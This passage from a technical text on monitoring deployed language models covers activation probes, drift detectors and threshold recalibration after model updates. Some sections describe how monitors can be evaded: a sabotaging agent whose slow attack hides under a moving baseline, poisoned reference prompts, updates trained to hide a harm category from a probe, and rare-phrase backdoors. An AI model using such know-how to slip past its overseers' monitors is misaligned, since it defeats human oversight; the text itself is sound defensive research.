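The coding example assumed that the monitor works equally well before and after the change, but a covariate shift can also bring in inputs on which a probe fails. The clearest evidence from activations comes from Kramár and colleagues, who trained most of their Gemini probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts padded with entire code repositories. The length and content of the surrounding text changed, while the definition of a cyberattack stayed the same.

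The linear probes in the table combine token scores by taking either their mean or their highest running average. An attention probe learns how to weight each token and takes the weighted average. A windowed attention probe does this within every ten-token window and keeps the highest result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, found another design automatically. For comparison, the last row shows a language model that reads the prompt as text.

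| Monitor | False positives, short | False positives, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Windowed attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
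| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The designs differ little on short prompts, but on long ones the plain mean and ordinary attention miss most attacks, and the highest running average raises many false alarms. Windowed attention largely avoids both problems, even when trained without long examples. Adding long examples to the ordinary attention probe's training data worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

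Inputs can shift in ways other than length. The windowed attention probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

These error rates also show that a developer can't rely on the flag rate to reveal a failing probe. Suppose long prompts grow from almost nothing to 5% of harmless traffic, and the rates in the table hold in deployment. The flag rate of the running-average probe, which still catches attacks hidden in long prompts, rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, and a CUSUM would detect that easily. The mean probe misses nearly all of those attacks, but its flag rate only falls from 1.05% to 1.02%.

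### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a developer should raise an alarm only when the deployed model makes substantially more errors, not whenever the distribution of inputs or scores changes. Shifts happen constantly, many do no damage, and each unnecessary alarm leads to an investigation or a retraining. A change in prevalence can even lower the error rate if cases that the model handles well become more common.

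Their method works with any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. The average loss is called the risk. The developer first estimates the risk on labelled cases from before deployment and computes an upper confidence limit U for it. During deployment, the developer computes a lower confidence limit L for the average risk so far, using a method that is valid at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when

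L > U + tolerance

If the chance that U fails and the chance that L ever fails are each at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift is at most 5%. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 labelled cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk, and they chose a tolerance of 5 points. With those margins, a model with a 10% error rate in testing would trigger an alarm only once L exceeded 17.5%.

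On images, they found that how large a shift looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. They took a network trained on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits that had been blurred, moved within the image or scribbled over. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the changes. They also added three strengths of fog to photographs and monitored how often a model's set of candidate labels contained the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently did harm.

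This is harder to apply to a misuse monitor, because attacks are rare and changes can come late. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, missing all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to the monitor's error rate, so these misses alone would never exceed a tolerance of 5 points. The loss has to give missed attacks far more weight, or the developer has to measure errors separately for harmful and harmless exchanges. Averaging over the whole deployment also dilutes a late change. If the risk is 2% for a million exchanges and then jumps to 12%, the average takes another million exchanges to reach 7%. Restarting the evidence at every exchange, as an e-detector does, removes this dilution but gives up the lifetime guarantee.

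The larger obstacle is that the method needs true labels, though they may arrive late or cover only some of the cases. A bank eventually learns which loans went unpaid, but a chatbot provider needs someone to read the requests to find out which were malicious, and a random sample of 10,000 exchanges may contain a single harmful one. The method needs labels because it is meant to detect concept shift, which leaves unlabelled scores unchanged. Those scores can also stay almost unchanged while errors multiply, as happened with the mean probe on long prompts.

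### Making a few labels go further

A second model can label far more cases than people can, but its labels contain errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine labels with a few true ones:

estimated error rate = machine's estimate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − machine's estimate, both on labelled cases)

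Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, people find 9% wrong and the judge finds 7%. The judge appears to miss two percentage points of errors, so the corrected estimate is 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is. If the judge is good, the estimate also varies less than one based on the labelled answers alone, so the confidence limit L reaches the alarm level sooner. The rest of the procedure follows Podkopaev and Ramdas and has the same kind of guarantee.

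Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and other benchmark questions. At each step, one answer had a true label and 15 did not. From step 200, they used harder questions, which a larger model had also failed to answer, and by step 280 the average error rate had passed the permitted limit. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, about 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit. A monitor that used only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps.

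The gain depended on the judge. With a judge of 3 billion parameters and full weight on its labels, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted that weight using past data, the alarm came at step 509. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at step 461 with full weight and step 450 with adjusted weight.

In a similar test on photographs with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. Some true labels are therefore worth having even when machine labels are plentiful. But both tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

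A developer could apply the same method to a probe, checking the probe's verdicts in place of the model's output and using a slower text classifier as the judge. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It would be harder than their question-answering task, where errors were common, because harm is rare.

### Reweighting a conformal test

A conformal martingale bets on the rank of each new score among earlier ones, so it can raise an alarm at any change in the mix of traffic, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise the method for this. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to keep the bets but allow for mild covariate shifts. WATCH ranks the size of the model's error on each case, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual value, rather than a monitor's scores, so it needs a true label for every case it ranks.

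WATCH gives each earlier case a weight equal to how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were before. This is the inverse of the weight in the coding example, because WATCH makes old cases resemble new traffic instead of the other way round. The weighted p-value is

p = (weight of cases with larger errors + u × weight of cases with equal errors) / total weight

where u is again a random number between 0 and 1 and the new case counts among the cases with equal errors. In the earlier example of a p-value, nine cases had values from 0.02 to 0.35, the new one had 0.15, and p was 0.24. Suppose these values are errors, and the new case and the two larger errors come from coding. If coding has grown from 20% to 30% of traffic, each coding case gets a weight of 1.5 and each other case 0.875. The total weight is 3 × 1.5 + 7 × 0.875 = 10.625, and with u = 0.4,

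p = (2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5) / 10.625 = 0.34

Coding requests are now more common, so a large error on one is less surprising and the bet against the baseline gains less from it.

The weights come from a small classifier that learns to tell recent inputs from old ones. WATCH starts the classifier, and begins using its weights in the main martingale, only when the wealth of a second martingale passes a set level. The second martingale uses inputs without their labels, and its bets are on each input's distance from its nearest neighbours. Prinster and colleagues interpret the two martingales together.

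| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, handled by the weights |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for the weights |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is incomplete when both types of shift happen together. A new group of users whose requests also deserve different labels would make both martingales rise, and the table would attribute the alarm to the covariate shift alone. A label shift can also make the two types harder to tell apart. If harmful requests double in prevalence, an ambiguous request becomes about twice as likely to be harmful, so the relation between input and label changes even though the definition of harm stays the same.

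Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables of data and on images, not on language models. In a mild shift on records of medical spending, a standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one raised none and the model's prediction ranges still contained at least the intended 90% of true values. On photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when under half the images were slightly brightened, but it did when 70% were severely brightened. Alarms also depend on how well the weights are estimated. In a simulation where a straight line could not separate old inputs from new ones, weights from a linear classifier led to an alarm, while weights from a small neural network did not.

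The table gives the average number of observations between a concept shift and the alarm for WATCH and for the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

| Data | WATCH, 1% lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% lifetime limit | WATCH, run length of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
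| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast under a lifetime limit on false alarms. Under a minimum average run length instead, its advantage was small on one dataset and absent on another. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights don't speed up detection, though they are useful for preventing alarms.

WATCH's false alarm guarantee requires the weighted p-values to be independent when nothing unexpected has happened. The first four versions of the paper stated that exact weights always ensure this, but Prinster and colleagues found a gap in the proof while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5. The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order.

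Three coin tosses show why the condition matters. The first two are fair. If they differ, the third always repeats the second, and if they match, the third is fair. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but the second helps predict the third. A gambler can use this to place a bet with an expected payout of 13/12 instead of one, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

The correction does not affect the experiments, because WATCH tests for covariate shift by assuming that observations are independent, and independence implies the new condition. Conversations may not meet this condition, since a user who asks a harmless question and then a suspicious one may continue differently from a user who asks them in the opposite order. Another problem in practice is that, once the weights are in use, WATCH compares every new case with the same fixed set of old ones, which makes the p-values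 dependent. Prinster and colleagues can restore the guarantee by drawing a new comparison set for each case, or by assuming that the set is large enough to match the true distribution.

### Measuring the mix without reading the requests

Reweighting and separate monitors both require the developer to know what people are asking for, but privacy rules may forbid anyone to read the requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs in a suite of office software with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift replaces each request with 21 structured descriptors, never exports the text and doesn't use activations. A language model inside the protected environment assigns 17 of the descriptors, such as the user's intent, subject, formality and urgency. The other four,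 including length and language, come directly from the request.

For each descriptor, ProxyDrift compares the distribution in live traffic with the distribution in a test set, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions with no overlap. Because a raw distance is hard to interpret, it then shuffles the test set's percentages among the categories many times and computes

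alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling

with negative values set to zero. For a single descriptor with two categories, coding and everything else, a test set with 20% coding and live traffic with 30% have a distance of about 0.10. The average after shuffling is about 0.27, so the alignment is 0.63. An overall score averages the descriptors, with less weight for those that mostly repeat others.

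Levit and colleagues compared a week of requests for Excel documents with the test set that Microsoft's developers had built by hand over the years, and found an alignment of only 0.284. A synthetic test set of about 1,000 requests, which they generated to match the live statistics, reached 0.917. The product's accuracy score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. A probe's threshold could likewise be wrong if its calibration set no longer resembles the traffic, as happened in Gao's test on planted instructions.

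The descriptors could serve as the groups for reweighting or for separate monitors, and a daily count of each would reveal a growing group. Only seven of the descriptors reliably helped to predict users' satisfaction, as rated in 5,293 exchanges, which gives some indication of which shifts matter. But ProxyDrift measures difference and doesn't provide a sequential alarm. It labels scores below one third "bad" and above two thirds "good", but these limits aren't tied to a false alarm rate. It also can't detect a change that its 21 descriptors don't capture.

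### Fixed and moving baselines

All of these methods compare the present with an earlier period, and the developer has to decide whether that period stays fixed. If a chatbot is popular with students, a fixed baseline from August would trigger alarms all autumn. A moving baseline, such as the previous seven days, adjusts to seasonal changes in use and triggers far fewer alarms.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared a fixed baseline with a moving one in a simulated group of five language-model agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep changing too. The researchers reduced the group's responses at each step to one number and raised an alarm when it was too many standard deviations from its baseline average. With a baseline fixed at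 steps 100 to 300, the agents' learning soon caused repeated false alarms. With a baseline of the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the alarm limits.

They then had one agent start sabotaging the others at step 400 by giving a meaningless stock reply to up to 75% of their questions. When the sabotage reached full strength within 10 steps, it stood out clearly against the moving baseline. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with it, and the chart mostly stayed within its limits. The slow sabotage also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast attack but partly recovered, while after the slow one it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

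A monitor whose baseline covers the last w observations has only w observations in which to detect a sudden and lasting shift. The window gradually fills with shifted data, and once it contains nothing else, the chance of an alarm falls back to the ordinary false alarm rate. Replacing the chart with a CUSUM doesn't remove this limit, because the scores it adds up return to normal too. Helm and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how sabotage affects the chart, that sufficiently slow sabotage can evade a moving baseline.

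A moving baseline can also hide a slow rise in a flag rate. Suppose a service has a million exchanges a day, and growing misuse steadily raises its flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2% over two years. If the baseline is the average of the previous seven days, it lags four days behind, so each day's expected count is only about 0.4% above it. At the start, that is 4 flags above a baseline of 1,000, while the standard deviation of the daily count from chance alone is about 32. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation tends to rise only when the count averages more than a quarter of a standard deviation, or 8 flags, above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the expected count would be three standard deviations above it after about three months.

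Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and detect every adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that uses only the scores, since a slow rise caused by new customers can look exactly like one caused by misuse. Labels can distinguish the two. A developer could use a moving baseline for immediate alarms and a fixed one for a monthly comparison, and have people label a random sample when the gap from the fixed baseline is large. If the sample shows that the monitor still works and that misuse has not grown, the developer can adopt a new fixed baseline. Choosing that baseline needs the same care, because any misuse already under way in the chosen period will be treated as normal.

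## Updates to the monitored model

A baseline describes only one version of the model. After an update, the probe can score the same prompt differently, so the old threshold may flag a different share of harmless exchanges even if users send the same requests.

### How an update moves the scores

A developer fits a linear probe's weights w to the old model's activations. If an update moves a prompt's activation from x to x′, the probe's score before applying the function σ changes by w·(x′ − x). Only the part of the movement along w affects the score, and even a small movement in that direction shifts it.

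In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The updates had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. The angle of rotation predicted the change in AUROC poorly. At the probes' default threshold, however, the false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful was 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled successors.

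AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while many scores cross the threshold. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. A threshold for a 1% false positive rate sits at 2.33. If an update raises the mean by 0.5 and the spread by a fifth, the threshold is only

(2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of harmless scores exceed it. The table adds harmful scores that start with the same spread and a mean three standard deviations higher. Each update moves both groups in the same way.

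| Update | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Mean up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Spread up by a fifth | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| Both | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Mean down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The drop in the last row is the easiest to overlook, because fewer harmless users complain and the extra attacks that get through go unnoticed.

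### A change with a known date

The earlier alarm rules are meant to detect changes at unknown times, but developers usually know when they will update a model. Before any user reaches the new version, they can run a stored set of reference prompts through both versions and compare the scores, instead of waiting for evidence to build up in live traffic. In the example, 1,000 harmless reference prompts would produce about 10 flags on the old model and 64 on the new one.

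A developer who relied on live traffic would notice the change quickly but could not tell from the alarm whether the users or the model had changed. A CUSUM designed for a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 6.4%, with the safe threshold of 13.8, would raise an alarm about 210 exchanges after the update. It would then raise another about every 210 exchanges, because 6.4% is now the normal rate.

Reference prompts can also settle that question when nobody announced an update, for example because one team runs the model and another runs the monitor. If live scores shift but hourly reference scores don't, the traffic has changed. If the reference scores shift too, the cause is at least partly the model, the monitor or the serving system. Rounding should rarely affect the result of this test, since it flipped very few of Khatri's verdicts on identical prompts.

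If a probe reads responses, the developer has to store the old responses as well, or the new model's different wording will also affect the scores. These probes may be more fragile than probes that read prompts. In 12 comparisons in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Many developers release an update in stages, which makes an abrupt change look gradual. If 5% of traffic goes to the new model in the example, the overall flag rate rises from 1% to only 1.27%. Monitoring the two versions separately avoids this problem.

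### Sixteen updates at a fixed threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far real updates move the operating point. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts on the older of two public models, set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates, with five probes per test and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They counted an update as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

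The prompts came from two labelled collections, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Phase 1 used Aegis 2.0 except in the two tests marked W, and Phase 2 used only WildGuardMix. "Chat" marks a model trained to follow instructions. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) and DPO (training on preferences between answers) are stages of that training.

| Phase | Update | Change in false positive rate, 1% threshold | Same, 5% threshold | Detection, 1% threshold | Change in AUROC |
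|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | × 5.2 | 40% to 79% | −0.0058 |
| 1 | Mistral 0.1, base to chat (W) | × 9.5 | × 3.5 | 71% to 89% | −0.0039 |
| 1 | Gemma 2, base to chat | × 6.8 | × 3.0 | 41% to 68% | +0.0014 |
| 1 | Llama 3, base to chat | × 2.4 | × 1.8 | 42% to 54% | +0.0048 |
| 1 | Llama 3, base to chat (W) | × 2.1 | × 1.6 | 70% to 80% | +0.0050 |
| 1 | Llama 3.1, base to chat | × 2.2 | × 1.8 | 41% to 54% | +0.0042 |
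| 1 | Qwen 2.5, base to chat | × 1.6 | × 1.2 | 37% to 43% | +0.0040 |
| 1 | OLMo 2, base to chat | × 3.1 | × 2.1 | 38% to 57% | +0.0043 |
| 1 | Llama 3 to 3.1, base | × 3.2 | × 1.8 | 42% to 57% | −0.0002 |
| 2 | Mistral 0.1 to 0.2, chat | × 0.06 | × 0.11 | 74% to 37% | −0.0043 |
| 2 | Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | × 2.3 | × 1.6 | 77% to 84% | −0.0006 |
| 2 | Qwen 2 to 2.5, chat | × 1.0 | × 0.7 | 74% to 70% | −0.0040 |
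| 2 | Phi 3 to 3.5, chat | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | 73% to 74% | −0.0010 |
| 2 | OLMo 2, base to SFT | × 5.9 | × 3.7 | 71% to 90% | +0.0030 |
| 2 | OLMo 2, SFT to DPO | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | 83% to 84% | +0.0004 |
| 2 | OLMo 2, DPO to final | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | 83% to 84% | 0.0000 |
| 2 | Tulu 3, SFT to DPO | × 0.8 | × 0.6 | 83% to 78% | −0.0007 |
| 2 | Tulu 3, DPO to final | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | 83% to 81% | −0.0001 |

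In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from all the divisions. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any test. Eleven of the 18 tests showed damage at the 1% threshold, and six at the 5% threshold. In ten of the eleven, the probe flagged more inputs of every kind, which caused extra false alarms. In the other, the Mistral update from version 0.1 to 0.2, it flagged far fewer inputs, and detection fell by half.

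Some of the smaller factors are hard to distinguish from chance. A 1% threshold set from 1,000 prompts depends on about ten scores, so it can miss its target badly even on the model it came from. Shire and Kim tested whether the old thresholds missed by more than chance would explain on the seven Phase 1 updates with Aegis prompts. At 1%, they could confirm this only for Mistral and Gemma. At 5%, where more scores determine the threshold, they confirmed it for all but Qwen.

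### Why the two phases differ

Eight of the nine tests in Phase 1 showed damage, but only three of the nine in Phase 2 did. This may be because turning a base model into a chat model changes it more than a later revision does, but the phases also differed in other ways. In Phase 1, both models received the bare prompt, and the probe averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens. In Phase 2, the chat models received prompts in their own chat format, and the probe averaged only over the user's message. In Phase 2, but not in Phase 1, Shire and Kim also fixed in advance the rule for selecting updates.

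The way a probe reads the prompt matters. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the formatted prompt in Phase 2, and reselected the layer to suit it, the two rises in false positives disappeared, while the chat versions of Llama and Qwen showed large falls. They also cite an anonymous submission, *The Base Case* (2026), which found that updates to models that had already had their first chat training moved a threshold less than updates to base models, so the kind of update may explain part of the difference. Phase 2 is closer to what a developer of a public chatbot would do, and damage in three of its nine tests is enough to justify checking after every update.

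Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores account for most of the change in the false positive rate, as in the normal example. For 63 combinations of update and layer in Phase 2, Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the combinations, but in only 77% of those where the rate had clearly changed. Shifting the mean alone did so in 73% and 41%, respectively.

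### Three checks compared

Shire and Kim compared three ways to find damaging updates without labelling new prompts.

- The ranking check re-scores old labelled prompts and flags an update if AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or to below 0.70. These limits come from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.
- The rate check re-scores harmless reference prompts and estimates how the false positive rate has changed. It takes their mean and standard deviation on each model and calculates the share of a normal distribution above the threshold. It flags an update if that share has at least doubled or halved. In the earlier example, the share rises by a factor of 6.4.
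- The general shift check compares the two sets of harmless scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which Leong also used, and flags any significant difference.

They ran the checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from Phase 1, about two thirds of which were damaged.

| Check | Damaging changes caught | Harmless changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate at the threshold | 91.8% | 89.8% |
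| Any shift in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The ranking check missed almost all the damaging updates because updates rarely changed the order of the scores. The general check reacted to changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that hardly affected the share of scores above the threshold. If only a third of updates were damaging, as in Phase 2, and each check performed as well as it did here, 82% of the rate check's flags would be correct, compared with 51% of the general check's.

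Counting the reference prompts above the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as the rate check. The count caught 93.6% of the cases of damage and cleared 88.6% of the other cases. Counting doesn't assume a normal distribution, so it is a sensible default when the developer has enough prompts.

### Setting a new threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, the developer can choose a new threshold from the updated model's scores on the same reference prompts. To do this, the developer needs to have kept the prompts, not just their old scores. The prompts should come from the same kind of traffic as the original calibration set. In the nine Phase 1 tests, a new threshold based on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

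Setting a new threshold after an update doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the first row of the table, detection was 40% before the update. After the update it was 79%, but the probe was also flagging 15% of harmless prompts. With the new threshold, detection was 35%.

The averages also hide how much a single threshold can miss by. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of harmless examples:

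n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error, with about 95% confidence. For p = 1% and n = 1,000, r is 63%, so the actual rate could easily be 0.4% or 1.6%. Keeping the error to at most 25% requires 6,400 examples. A developer who wants a certified upper limit can use the ranking method and minimum sample sizes given earlier for single tasks.

Berlin recalibrates the whole range of scores at every release, so that a threshold of 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Other software that uses the scores can keep its thresholds. On held-out credit-card transactions, the false positive rates were within 2.3% of target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% for a target of 0.01%. Berlin did not test this on activations.

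After an update, setting a new threshold doesn't make the old baseline usable for change detection, because the rest of the score distribution has moved too. The developer can collect a new baseline by running the old and new models together on live traffic for a while before the switch.

### Contaminated reference prompts

As with the original calibration set, a few harmful prompts among the reference prompts can push a strict threshold far too high. These prompts might be included through labelling mistakes or added by someone with access to the set. When Shire and Kim deliberately contaminated 1% of a 1,000-prompt set, the recalibrated monitors detected less than 2% of harmful prompts, although their false positive rate looked excellent.

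Developers should therefore restrict who can change the set, keep a record of every change, and have someone read its highest-scoring prompts before using them. They should also test each new threshold on labelled harmful prompts stored elsewhere.

Using live traffic as the reference is riskier still, even without an attacker. One method sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. If the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, the method treats the extra harmful requests as normal. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection then fell to 21–32%.

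Harmless prompts can't show whether the monitor has stopped detecting a particular kind of harm. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide a single category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without setting off the ranking or rate check. A test on several dozen labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three successful updates, though Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack's results.

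### When recalibration is not enough

Recalibration works only if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Varshney (2026) demonstrates this with constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Shifting every score by the same amount cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% and left AUROC unchanged. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the harmful signal had weakened. Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old one. If the points lie close to a rising line, the order has survived and a new threshold is enough, but it probably won't be enough if they scatter widely.

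Changing the test data can also degrade the ranking. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another detected at most 14.4% of hazards after recalibration to a 5% false positive rate, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark.

Updating a model can also make its monitors less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, but in only 1.9% after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes related to refusals least. For harmfulness, the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points even with a threshold chosen for the updated model,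 so recalibration can't recover the loss. Shire and Kim saw much smaller falls in AUROC after similar fine-tuning and could not explain the difference.

But the signal is usually still there, and retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Developers can also repair a probe without labels by running ordinary prompts through both models, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This method recovered at least half the lost AUROC, or raised AUROC above 0.70, for all 111 probes that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target, so developers should set a new threshold after using one.

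A probe can also use coordinates that are recomputed when the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each exchange by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed anchor prompts. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the same probe. The AUROC of these probes fell less after updates than that of standard probes, but transfer to other models sometimes failed even where the property was still easy to read from the activations. Stable AUROC doesn't ensure a stable false positive rate for these probes either.

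### How similar the old and new activations are

Another approach compares the models' activations without a probe. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, tested three measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among prompts. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Raju's own measure, Shesha, uses the ranking of distances between pairs of prompts.

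Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers, and tracked how well a classifier could still recognise sentiment. The false alarms in the table come from a separate test with small changes to model weights. They are alarms raised when accuracy had fallen by less than 1%.

| Measure | Rank correlation with lost accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
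| Shesha | 0.927 | 7.3% |
| CKA | 0.937 | 7.3% |
| Procrustes distance | 0.935 | 44% |

A chart in the same paper gives 6.5% for Shesha and 38.7% for Procrustes distance, but the gap is large either way. Shesha gave earlier warning than CKA in 19 of the 26 models and tied in the rest. Across 23 pairs of base and chat models, Shesha registered about twice as much change as CKA.

Similarity measures such as CKA don't show whether a particular threshold still works, because they cover the whole representation, while a linear probe depends on one direction in it. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false positive rate more than tripled.

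High similarity can also be hard to interpret. Varshney estimated the direction between harmful and harmless prompts twice on the same unchanged model, using different prompts. The cosine similarity of the two estimates was between 0.978 and 0.994, depending on the layer. A similarity of 0.98 after an update may therefore fall short of 1 only because of sampling noise. To judge it, a developer has to know how closely repeated estimates on one model agree.

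### An earlier audit of outputs

A model's behaviour can change even when a probe remains stable. Varshney cites work by Kadadekar (2026) in which four-bit quantisation reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points, although quantisation hardly affects most probes. Detecting such changes requires checking the model's outputs.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to the old and new models, score the responses for a property such as toxicity, and bet that the scores differ:

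new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε

A small neural network learns the function φ from earlier prompts. The auditor tolerates a change of up to ε. If the actual change is at most ε, the expected payout is at most one, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm, here to 5%. The date of the update is known, but betting still lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

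The test was run with no tolerance for change on ten versions of Llama 3 with weakened safety training. It detected even the least altered version in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. When used to compare translation quality with some tolerance for change, it nearly always detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 prompts.

Richter and colleagues warn that the audit isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. Reference prompts for a probe have the same weakness, since neither method can reveal a change that none of its prompts trigger.

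## What an alarm proves and what silence proves

An alarm means that a statistic has reached its threshold. To conclude that the model has become unsafe, a developer needs five further premises, and any of them can be false.

- The alarm did not arise by chance, as some always will.
- The baseline describes normal traffic. If the developer collected it over a quiet weekend, an ordinary Monday can set off the alarm.
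- The change came from the model. New users or a retrained probe can also move the scores.
- The scores rose because the property rose. A probe for harmful intent may also react to certain topics or to long prompts.
- More of the property means more harm. If a thousand more people ask for phishing emails and the model refuses them all, harmful intent has risen but the model is as safe as before.

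An alarm is evidence only that the scores no longer fit the baseline, and the strength of that evidence depends on the rule's false alarm rate. Finding the cause requires other observations.

### Checking for chance

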